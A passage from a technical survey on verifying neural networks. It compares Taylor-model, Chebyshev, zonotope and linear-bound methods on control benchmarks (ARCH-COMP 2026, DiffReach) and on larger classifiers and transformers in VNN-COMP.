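For the upper end of the example, λ is zero and the limit is 1.15. For the lower end, λ is 1.45, close to L₂, and the limit is 0.064. Their program takes the best of the three bounds, which here gives [0.8934, 0.9296], about as tight as the layer-by-layer Taylor model of order 2.

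The difficult part is finding L₃ for a deep network, and Entesari and Fazlyab build it up one layer at a time. With a single neuron of weight w in each layer, their rule reduces to

new L₃ = s₃w³L₁³ + 3s₂w²L₁L₂ + s₁wL₃,

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ on the right belong to the layers so far, w stands for the size of the weight, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ limit the first three derivatives of the activation function. For tanh they are 1, 0.77 and 2. The first term comes from the new activation's own third derivative and the last passes on the constant from earlier layers. The middle term arises because both parts are curved. In wider layers, the sizes of whole rows of weights replace w, and the rule adds up contributions from all the neurons in the previous layer.

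With w = 2, the constant is 16 after one layer, 217 after two and 2,140 after three. Much of this growth is real, since the magnitude of the third derivative at zero is 160 after two layers and 1,344 after three. The rest comes from summing absolute values, so terms with opposite signs don't cancel. In the two-neuron example, L₃ is 4, although the third derivative of f never exceeds 1.49 on [−0.2, 0.2].

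L₃ holds at every input point, so a program that splits the domain computes it only once. But if each of n inputs can vary by ε, the cubic term is L₃(ε√n)³/6, which grows with n. For the 784 pixels of a small image, it is 21,952 times as large as for one input.

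## Tests on neural-network controllers

Most work that combines Taylor models with neural networks is about control. A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a drone's position and speed, and returns a command, such as a thrust for the motors. Engineers often train a small network to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The verifier must then prove that the system stays safe, or reaches its goal, from every starting state in a given box.

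Taylor models are well suited to control problems. The state usually has between two and twelve variables, so a polynomial in all of them is manageable. The laws of motion are mostly smooth, and the networks are small. The network also computes its command from the state, and the command then changes that state, so a program that doesn't track how the command depends on the state adds further overestimation at every step.

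### How errors build up in a control loop

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up. The controller reads the state at regular intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command constant between readings. For each interval, the verifier bounds the command and then computes a flowpipe, which encloses the states the physical system can reach up to the next reading. The verifier computes an enclosure because no algorithm can decide exactly which states a general nonlinear system can reach.

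A made-up system with one variable shows why the link between state and command matters. At each step the new state is x + u, where x is the current state and u is the command, and the verifier has proved that u is always within 0.01 of −0.8x. Each new state is therefore within 0.01 of 0.2x. If the starting states fill [−1, 1], all states lie within about ±0.0125 after ten steps.

If the program passes only ranges between the network and the physics, it adds [−1, 1] and [−0.81, 0.81] and gets [−1.81, 1.81]. The set grows by a factor of about 1.8 per step and reaches about ±360 after ten steps.

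A Taylor model does much better, because the linear terms combine to 0.2x. But the remainders still add as intervals, so a remainder of ±r in the state becomes ±(r + 0.8r + 0.01) in the next step and reaches ±4.5 after ten steps. To get ±0.0125, the program has to absorb the remainder into the variables after each step, as shrink wrapping and preconditioning do for orbits.

Linear terms are enough in this example because everything in it is linear. Higher-order terms help only if the dynamics or the controller's output curves noticeably over the set of states, so tests are needed to measure how often that happens.

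Wang and colleagues sort the existing tools by what they bound. Some enclose only the set of reachable states, which lets their developers combine existing programs for networks and for physics. These tools often do well on simple problems, but their errors build up when the physics is nonlinear or the starting set is large. Others enclose the function that takes each starting state to its later state. These tools track how later states depend on starting states throughout, but they have to multiply polynomials in many variables.

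### From Verisig to CROWN-Reach

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) verifies the network with tools made for analysing physical systems. The sigmoid of z is the value at time 1 of g, which starts at ½ and changes at the rate z · g(1 − g). Replacing every neuron with such an equation turns the network into a hybrid system, which switches between differential equations. Existing solvers can then analyse the network together with the physical system it controls. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on one controller trained by reinforcement learning and on another that imitates a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by optimisation.

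ReachNN, from 2019, can handle only a few state variables because it must sample the whole network on a grid. Verisig 2.0, from 2021, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer and uses preconditioning, but it needs differentiable activation functions, which rules out ReLU. POLAR, a 2021 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2022, also handles ReLU.

POLAR-Express followed in 2023, with tighter polynomials for ReLU and parallel processing of the neurons in each layer. On one benchmark with a ReLU controller, it produced tighter flowpipes than POLAR and took 1.8 seconds instead of 7.1. Wang and colleagues also compared it with six other tools on systems with up to 12 state variables, and concluded that it was the fastest and gave the tightest sets. This result supports carrying the dependence on the starting state around the whole loop, which only POLAR-Express and Verisig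 2.0 do among the seven tools. But Wang and colleagues were testing their own tool, and the asteroid tests of COSY and AWA showed how much such results can depend on settings.

Christian Schilling, Marcelo Forets and Sebastián Guadalupe published a different combination in 2022, which is used in the program JuliaReach. Their method applies Taylor models to the physics and zonotopes to the network, and converts between them whenever the controller reads the state. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) uses the same symbols for the network and the physics, which preserves linear dependence through the whole loop. Its program merges symbols to limit computation, and uses the remaining ones to decide how to split the starting set.

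CROWN-Reach, from 2024, combines linear bounds for the network with the Taylor-model solver Flow* for the physics. It also splits the starting set and searches for counterexamples by sampling. Accounts differ on how well it preserves the link between state and command. According to Shen and Chou, such combinations typically turn the Taylor model into a box before applying CROWN. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) write in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically. Both descriptions could be right, because CROWN can compute its bounds over a box and the program can then insert the Taylor model into the resulting linear functions. That would keep the link to the starting state, but CROWN would compute its bounds without using the relations between the state variables.

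### The 2026 competition

The report by Sasaki and colleagues covers the eighth round of a yearly friendly competition for verifying neural-network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Developers could tune their own tools for each benchmark, and the organisers say they don't aim to rank the tools.

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tool has to prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. The TORA benchmark models a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools each took to complete a proof. "Unknown" means the tool ran but could neither prove nor disprove the property, and a dash means the tool has no result for that benchmark.

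| Benchmark (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller (4) | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller (4) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle (4) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum (2) | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller (4) | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control (6) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
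| Navigation, standard controller (4) | 412 | 135 | unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller (4) | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor (12) | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart and pole (4) | 227, smaller box | unknown | – |

Two more properties, one for an airplane and one for a double pendulum with another controller, are false. All three tools showed this in under seven seconds by finding a run that violates the property. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, every answer took less than half a second. The benchmark requires safety under every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools considered only simplified pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the worst.

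Several of POLAR's developers co-wrote the *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022), but neither POLAR-Express nor Verisig 2.0 took part in the ARCH-COMP competition in 2026. None of the four tools that took part passes Taylor models through the network. For that step, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes, and CROWN-Reach and immrax use linear bounds.

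Linear dependence on the starting state, with some splitting, was enough for JuliaReach on most of these problems. It modelled the physics with Taylor models of order 3 to 5 in time but only order 1 in the starting state. Where that was too coarse, it split the starting box, into 72 parts for the double pendulum and 240 for TORA with the ReLU controller.

The clearest exception is the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors whose controller, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, has to bring it to a given altitude. The starting positions and velocities each vary by ±0.4, which is wide compared with the other benchmarks. CORA, whose polynomial zonotopes can represent curved sets, finished in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when all six ranges were a hundred times narrower. This suggests that higher-order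 terms help on wide sets, but the tools differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. CORA failed on the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach solved by splitting.

On the navigation task, how the controller was trained made more difference than which tool was used. A robot has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. One controller was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the property about 180 times faster for the set-trained controller than for the standard one, and JuliaReach could prove it only for the set-trained controller.

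The docking benchmark has been unsolved for years. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear rule. The margin is also small, since the limit is 0.403 at the corner of the starting box nearest the target and the highest starting speed is 0.396. JuliaReach could prove the property when it halved the range of starting velocities.

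In the cart-and-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the loop runs 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the enclosures grow. CORA succeeded only when each side of the starting box was shrunk to 40% of its original length.

The fourth tool, immrax, doesn't use Taylor models. It proved the cruise control property in 0.12 seconds and two of the TORA properties in about 0.04 seconds each, faster than any other tool. But it assumes the controller reacts continuously, which changes the problem. The single pendulum, for instance, violates its property under that assumption, although the other tools proved it for a controller that acts at intervals.

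Progress between 2025 and 2026 was mainly in speed, and hardly any result changed from unsolved to solved. After JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, its running time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 on TORA with the ReLU controller.

### DiffReach: simpler polynomials on a graphics processor

Graphics processors work fastest on arrays of fixed size, but the number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model varies and grows quickly with the number of variables. DiffReach, which Shen and Chou released in 2026, therefore keeps only the constant and linear terms. An extended form adds the product of time with each state variable and the square of time. For a system with 72 state variables, a full quadratic in the state and time needs 2,775 coefficients for each state variable, while the linear form needs 74 and the extended form 147.

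At each reading, CROWN encloses the network between two parallel linear functions, which together form a new Taylor model. Until the next reading, DiffReach treats the command as a constant extra state variable and computes the flowpipe by Picard iteration in short steps. In the extended form, it replaces the products with an interval before each use of CROWN, which loses little accuracy because the steps are short.

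Shen and Chou ran all their tests on one graphics card. In the first test, a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons modeled the system by predicting the next state from the current one. Over ten steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than CROWN, and its sets were only slightly looser. CROWN's sets were tighter because it propagated bounds through all ten steps together. That amounts to analyzing a network ten times as deep, and CROWN's running time grows with the square of the depth, which explains part of the difference in speed.

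The second test used the known equations of a quadrotor and compared DiffReach with immrax. DiffReach was slightly slower, but its sets were much tighter. In up to 95% of cases, immrax returned infinite bounds, and its finite bounds stayed loose even when it split each starting set into 64 parts. However, the comparison used immrax's interval method rather than the newer polytope method that produced most of its competition results.

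DiffReach's fastest result on a large system is for six quadrotors connected by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. With positions and velocities uncertain by 0.05, DiffReach enclosed two seconds of flight in 0.198 seconds. A single quadrotor, with 12 variables, took 0.140 seconds. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as large as the set of states from 100,000 simulated runs. Those runs can miss extreme states, so the true overestimation may be smaller. Shen and Chou mention no neural controller in this test, so the result mainly shows how fast the Taylor-model part handles known physics.

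A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The bounds on the position of its tip were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the simulated ranges in the two directions. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4 but increased the computation time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

Long runs remain a problem. The next table compares the volume of DiffReach's sets with the volume from simulation on quadrotor tasks. The figures are medians over runs with finite bounds. The first column of figures covers a network that predicts the motion step by step, and the last two cover a network that controls a quadrotor whose motion follows differential equations.

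| Length of run | Network predicts the motion | Network controls the quadrotor | The same, split into 8 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 3 times as long | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 5 times as long | 1.89 | 18.6 | 6.24 |

These medians leave out the worst cases. Without splitting, the bounds became infinite in 42% of the control runs, and splitting lowered this to 24%. Keeping the linear dependence therefore delays the growth of the remainders but doesn't stop it.

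Because DiffReach is fast and its results are differentiable, a training program can use it to penalise large reachable sets. In the tests, this made the sets much tighter but slightly reduced accuracy. A planner can also use DiffReach while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou showed this with a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block and updated its plan about ten times a second. The guarantee covers the learned model of the block's motion, and it covers the real block only if someone also bounds the model's error.

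Controllers without a network can have the same trouble with long loops. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) uses Taylor models to verify controllers that choose each command by gradient descent, which improves a plan in small steps. For a cart and pole controlled ten times a second over five seconds, with eight descent steps each time, the program has to follow 400 updates. The formula for one component of the gradient has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator. To limit the errors, Le and colleagues apply shrink wrapping separately to the physical state and to the planned commands. Their two test systems have only four and six state variables.

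### Second-order bounds for a quadrotor controller

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their whole-network Taylor bounds on another quadrotor, with six state variables for position and velocity. The quadrotor's controller is a tanh network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs. It imitates a model predictive controller that steers the quadrotor around two spherical obstacles to a target. The run covers ten steps, or one second.

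The program bounds the next state as a single function of the current state that includes both the physics and the network. The state's direct effect and its effect through the controller can therefore cancel within a step. Between steps, the program stores the set of possible states as a rotated box, which doesn't record how those states depend on the starting state.

The test compares the second-order bounds with earlier first-order ones in the same branch-and-bound search, which splits the set until the bounds are within a given tolerance. The figures are averages over ten runs.

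| Tolerance | Bounds | Branches | Seconds | Milliseconds per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First-order | 908,000 | 320 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | Second-order | 120,000 | 109 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | First-order | 1,613,000 | 555 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | Second-order | 435,000 | 531 | 1.22 |

At the loose tolerance, the second-order bounds cut the number of branches by a factor of 7.6 and the time by a factor of three. At the tight tolerance, they cut the number of branches by a factor of 3.7, but each branch took 3.6 times as long. The total times differed by 24 seconds, which is less than the variation between runs.

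This is surprising, because the second-order formula should help most on small boxes, where its cubic remainder is tiny. A likely reason is that the program bounds the linear and quadratic terms separately. On small boxes, this leaves an excess proportional to the square of the box's width, as the first-order bounds do. The extra derivative information reduces that excess but doesn't make it shrink faster as the boxes get smaller.

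The code ran on a CPU, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect a GPU version to be faster. They didn't compare their bounds with CROWN or with layer-by-layer Taylor models. The test system has linear dynamics, so all the nonlinearity comes from a network with 67 neurons.

### Small networks with few inputs

The other controllers are small too. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs, though verifiers can handle some much larger networks in isolation. The organisers would like harder benchmarks with larger networks.

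The number of inputs matters more to a Taylor model than the number of neurons, because the polynomial's variables are the components of the starting state. A quadratic in the quadrotor's 12 variables has 91 coefficients. A wider network with the same inputs needs more polynomials, but each one stays the same length. Each additional layer also adds to the remainders, and these benchmark networks are too shallow to show how quickly that becomes a problem.

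A controller that steers by camera is much harder to verify this way, because every pixel that can vary adds a variable to the polynomials. The results for controllers with 12 inputs therefore can't show that the method would work for networks that process images.

An image classifier also processes each picture once, with no control loop, so overestimation can't compound from one step to the next. The improvement from ±360 to ±0.0125 in the one-variable example depends entirely on the loop. In a classifier, a Taylor model can exploit only the cancellation between neurons. Even for controllers, where the polynomials would be short, CROWN-Reach, immrax and DiffReach all use linear bounds for the network.

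## Evidence on larger networks

Larger networks can have more inputs, more layers and neurons, or different activation functions, and verifying them may require covering wider sets of inputs. Taylor models handle some of these changes much better than others. Adding inputs causes the most trouble because it increases the number of terms in every polynomial.

### Counting terms for an image

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits used as a small test for image classifiers. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a Taylor model needs 784 variables if every pixel can vary independently. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three values per pixel, needs 3,072. The table gives the number of terms in one full polynomial.

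| Degree | 784 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 308,505 | 4,723,201 |
| 3 | 80,931,145 | about 4.8 billion |

Every neuron needs its own polynomial. For a layer of 200 neurons on MNIST, degree-3 polynomials have about 16 billion coefficients in total, which take up 65 gigabytes in single precision. Most tools in the 2026 network verification competition ran on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Degree-2 polynomials for the same layer would fit, since they take up a quarter of a gigabyte. But the program must also bound each quadratic, and direct evaluation adds up the ranges of its 307,720 quadratic terms as if they could all reach their extremes at once.

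Convolutional networks, which most image classifiers use, have much shorter polynomials in their early layers. A neuron in the first layer typically depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which is 27 inputs, so its quadratic has 406 terms. After a second such layer, the patch is 5 × 5 pixels and the quadratic has 2,926 terms. By the eighth layer, the patch is 17 × 17 pixels and the quadratic has 377,146 terms. The final scores usually depend on the whole image, so storing only nonzero terms saves a lot of space in early layers and almost none at the end.

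Fitting one Bernstein polynomial to the whole network, as ReachNN does, is infeasible here. Even a polynomial of degree 1 in each pixel would require 2⁷⁸⁴ network evaluations.

### Two parameters in place of 784 pixels

Many realistic changes to a picture don't move each pixel separately. If the light gets brighter, all the pixels change together. We can describe a change in brightness and contrast with two numbers b and c, each between −1 and 1, and write a pixel with original value p as, for example,

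(1 + 0.3c) · p + 0.3b.

The picture still has 784 pixels, but each pixel's value is now a polynomial in the same two variables. A full polynomial of degree 4 has 15 terms in two variables, compared with about 16 billion in 784 variables.

Sharing the variables also tightens the bounds. If a neuron subtracts one pixel from another and only the brightness varies, the 0.3b terms cancel and the difference stays constant, whereas interval arithmetic would allow it to vary by ±0.6.

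Xie and Alanwar compared interval arithmetic with Taylor and Chebyshev polynomial methods on an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, about 360,000 weights and offsets, and 97.1% accuracy. The task was to prove that the predicted digit stayed the same when brightness changed by up to ±0.3 and contrast by up to ±30%. On 60 test digits, interval arithmetic proved nothing. Both polynomial methods worked, and at degree 4 the Chebyshev version covered on average 12% more of the allowed change than the Taylor version. When only the contrast varied, Chebyshev covered the full range for 58 digits and Taylor for 52.

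This is good evidence that polynomials can pass through a moderately deep network with hundreds of inputs. But the proof covers only images that differ in brightness and contrast, and a little independent noise in each pixel would require all 784 variables. Interval arithmetic is also a weak baseline. Xie and Alanwar give no results for linear bounds on these digits, and linear bounds could use the same two variables. Branch and bound would also need few pieces, since it would have only two variables to split.

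### Depth and the width of the input set

Another of their tests has only two inputs, so the number of terms is no obstacle and the effect of depth is easier to see. The networks sort points in the plane into three classes arranged as the arms of a spiral. The program tries to prove that a box around each point belongs entirely to one class. The table shows the percentage of the plane where it failed, for networks with three and six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons. Both networks are about 99% accurate, and both methods use degree 4.

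| Half-width of box | 3 layers, Taylor | 3 layers, Chebyshev | 6 layers, Taylor | 6 layers, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | – | – | 19.1 | 18.0 |
| 0.12 | 24.7 | 23.6 | 35.9 | 31.2 |
| 0.18 | 46.5 | 39.6 | 58.0 | 52.0 |

Some of these failures are correct, since a box that straddles the border between two classes has no single class. But both networks learned the same task equally well, so their true borders should be similar. Most of the increase from three layers to six therefore probably comes from remainders that grow with each layer. Raising the Chebyshev degree above 4 changed the percentages by only about one point.

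Splitting the boxes helped more than switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials. On the three-layer network with boxes of half-width 0.12, cutting each box in two lowered the Taylor figure from 24.7% to 22.1%, which is better than Chebyshev without splitting. Cutting each box in four lowered the Taylor figure to 20.8%. The Chebyshev version can also use splitting.

Every tanh neuron also adds an error symbol, so each layer adds about 200. Keeping only 128 of them worsened the result by at most 1.3 percentage points. The program can therefore handle wide layers without tracking an ever-growing number of error symbols.

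Xie and Alanwar tested wider ranges by passing sets through single layers of 16 tanh neurons with random weights. When the inputs to the neurons had a half-width of 0.5, the Taylor enclosure was 2% wider than the Chebyshev one. At half-width 2 it was three times as wide, and at half-width 6 it was 46 times as wide. The gap grows because tanh has poles at ±πi/2.

The factor of 46 exaggerates the practical difference, because tanh never leaves [−1, 1] and a well-designed tool would switch to the exact range when the polynomial becomes this inaccurate. This safeguard was deliberately left out of the comparison because switching discards the link to the inputs. Over two to four layers, the difference settled at about 30%, with Chebyshev enclosures 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as the true range and Taylor enclosures 1.7 to 2.1 times as wide.

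### Where the choice of polynomial made no difference

The same pattern appears in control loops. On TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, the Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures agreed to eight digits for the published starting box. Xie and Alanwar had to enlarge the box to find a difference. With a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version failed at 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev version at 102 times. With a tanh controller, they failed at 108 and 181 times, respectively. Doubling the Taylor degree to 8 didn't help.

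The difference in width between the enclosures grows slowly at first. With the sigmoid controller and a box 82 times as wide as the published one, the Taylor set was at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev set after five control steps. It was 2.2 times as wide after eight steps and 3.6 times as wide after nine, and the program aborted at the tenth.

These enormous boxes matter little for the safety property, which requires the state variables to stay within ±2. With that limit, both versions could prove safety for equally large boxes, because the true states reach the limit long before either enclosure breaks down. The Chebyshev version did better only with limits of ±4 or more. On the cruise-control benchmark with a tanh controller, it could start from sets 5% wider.

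The two versions performed equally well on a ReLU controller, and the Taylor version did slightly better on single ReLU layers. On classifiers, the two versions' results agreed to eight digits when the input set was small. When the set was very large, the property being checked was false. A better polynomial therefore helps only on networks with smooth activations, and only when the input set is between these sizes.

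### What verifies larger networks today

The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives the best picture of what works on larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had eleven teams, 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit, often of a minute or two.

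α,β-CROWN won, answering 3,164 questions, or 94%. It combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which mixes zonotopes, linear bounds and splitting, came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, came third with 2,679.

None of the 13 tool descriptions in the report by Ladner and colleagues mentions Taylor models. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for controllers, but it used ordinary zonotopes in that report.

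The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the benchmarks. "Disproved" means that it found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance check | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
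| TinyImageNet photos | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16, large photos | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. No questions remained open for the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, while 77 remained open for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGGNet16 result is less impressive than it sounds because some of its questions let only a single pixel vary. The CIFAR-100 and transformer questions are harder than average because the benchmark organisers removed the ones that basic CROWN could prove.

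Like the brightness test, the image generator has few inputs. It takes five numbers, a distance and four that control the scenery. One network turns them into a picture of a car on a road, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier bounds the two networks together, so it never has to treat the pixels as independent. A full quadratic in five variables has only 21 terms, and a full polynomial of degree 4 has 126, so this setup would be a fair test of Taylor models against linear bounds on networks with millions of parameters.

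### Splitting neurons

Linear bounds miss all the curvature that a Taylor model can represent. They still do well in the competition, largely because splitting compensates for the missing curvature and a verifier doesn't have to split the inputs.

In the earlier example of Bollig's network, which computes the larger of two numbers in [0, 1], linear bounds gave an upper limit of 1.5 because the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) was unstable. A verifier can consider two cases for that neuron instead of cutting the input box. If x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, the neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ and the network outputs x₁. Otherwise the neuron outputs zero and the network outputs x₂. The network's output is at most 1 in both cases, so splitting this one neuron gives the exact bound.

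This would take one split even if x₁ and x₂ were sums over thousands of pixels. In the worst case, k unstable neurons can still produce 2ᵏ cases, but a few well-chosen splits are often enough. On the collision-avoidance networks, the tool SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, proved 54 of the 139 properties that α,β-CROWN proved with splitting.

Splitting the input range helps even for a smooth activation, which doesn't become linear on any piece. For tanh on [−2, 2], the closest pair of parallel lines around the curve is 0.40 apart. Splitting the range at zero reduces the gap to 0.28, and splitting it into four equal pieces reduces the gap to 0.08 or less. The degree-3 Taylor polynomial around zero is off by 1.63 at −2 and 2.

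GenBaB, a 2025 method that is now part of α,β-CROWN, does this for general nonlinear functions. One of the competition's benchmarks covers networks that predict how to run a power grid, with formulas that include sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of its 69 questions. Entesari and Fazlyab list GenBaB as related work but did not test their second-order Taylor bounds against it.

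### Transformers

Transformers are the networks used in today's language models. Their attention layers multiply pairs of neuron values to get scores, apply a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and use the weights to average the values of other neurons.

Polynomials suit attention because it multiplies neurons together. A linear bound has to approximate the product of two neurons, while a polynomial of degree 2 can represent the product of two linear functions exactly. Attention also multiplies by the neurons it averages, which raises the degree to 3 without counting the effect of softmax. A full polynomial of degree 3 in the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image has 4.8 billion terms, which is too many to be practical unless a few parameters describe the perturbation.

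The competition's vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They classify about 60% of test images correctly. Their designers replaced a standard normalisation step with a simpler one to make verification easier. The colour values could change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and PyRAT proved 70.

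Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This would be a remarkable result, but it needs confirmation. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark is badly suited to catching false proofs because its designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample.

Xie and Alanwar developed a polynomial enclosure for softmax itself. Writing softmax as a fraction and bounding its denominator can fail on wide sets, because the enclosure of the denominator may include zero. They avoid the fraction. With three scores, let d₁ and d₂ be the other two scores minus the one of interest. The weight for that score is then

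σ(−d₁ − log(1 + e^(d₂ − d₁))),

where σ is the sigmoid. The program needs to approximate only two functions of one variable, log(1 + eˣ) and the sigmoid. The shared variables also record that when one weight rises, others must fall.

The test used the scores 1.5, 0 and −1. If each score can vary by ±r, the first one stays the largest for every r below 0.75. The table shows the largest r for which each method could prove that the first score stays the largest.

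| Method | Degree 1 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.576 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| Chebyshev | 0.614 | 0.622 | 0.613 |

Interval arithmetic reached 0.456, so most of the improvement comes from the linear terms. Chebyshev at degree 2 gave the best result, 0.654. Higher degrees did worse because the surrounding polynomial zonotope kept only terms up to degree 3 and moved the rest into error intervals. The experiments cover three scores and a small three-class classifier, but no complete attention layer.

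The competition's language benchmark uses a network of only about 4,000 parameters. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, but the proofs start from the 30 numbers and don't cover the language model that produced them.

### Whether polynomials could catch up

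Faster parallel hardware is one reason for optimism, since DiffReach, by Shen and Chou, already runs nearly linear Taylor models fast on a graphics processor. But DiffReach uses CROWN for the networks themselves, so its results support using short polynomials but offer little evidence for high-degree ones.

Keeping only the useful terms is more promising. The polynomials in the early layers of a convolutional network are short, and the program lost little accuracy in the spiral test when it discarded small error terms. A method could also keep quadratic terms for a few important combinations of inputs and treat the rest linearly, but this would need to be tested against using a few extra splits.

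Training can also make networks easier to verify by penalising wide bounds, so that the finished network has narrow ranges at every neuron. This helps all methods, but probably linear bounds the most. On a range of half-width w, a smooth function differs from its tangent by an amount proportional to w², so narrow ranges leave little curvature for a polynomial to capture. For ReLU, narrow ranges leave fewer neurons unstable.

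Even so, training doesn't eliminate the problem. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind, using 10,000 images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer. For one task, widening the network raised the share of such runs from 6.6% to 14.3%. For the same task with larger perturbations, the share was 1.3% for both the narrower and the wider network.

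The training also has drawbacks. The wider network in the first comparison classified 85.4% of images correctly, but the verifier could prove the answer robust for only 60.3%. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 sampled questions about these six networks unanswered, though the sample was weighted towards difficult questions.

These unanswered questions leave room for a better method, but the networks involved have thousands of inputs, and full polynomials are least practical at that size. Most of the competition's networks also use ReLU, and polynomial approximations of ReLU converge slowly as the degree rises. A polynomial method would save time only if its tighter bounds avoided enough splits to offset the extra time needed to compute them. On the 67-neuron controller, second-order bounds saved time overall at a loose tolerance but gave no net saving at a tight one. For large image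 classifiers, linear bounds with splitting currently look like the better choice.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A tighter bound is of little use if the network it was computed for behaves differently from the one that runs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that, besides ignoring floating-point rounding, verifiers often work on a copy of the network in ONNX, a standard file format. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. For example, its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without a formula. Cordeiro and colleagues would like either verifiers that check the program that runs or a guarantee that this program behaves like the verified copy.

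The 2026 competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both answers would count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. This makes the results repeatable, though a borderline case could still come out differently on another machine.

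A verifier can allow for rounding in the deployed network by widening its bounds. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 products in single precision. Whatever the order of the additions, the rounding error is at most about

784 · 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵

times the sum of the products' absolute values. The program can add this amount to the neuron's error interval and do the same in every layer, with a further allowance for the activation function. A Taylor model would put it in the remainder, and linear bounds would move their two lines slightly apart. The gap between real and floating-point numbers is therefore no reason to prefer one method over the other, although lower-precision formats, which many deployed networks use, need a much larger allowance. PyRAT already accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

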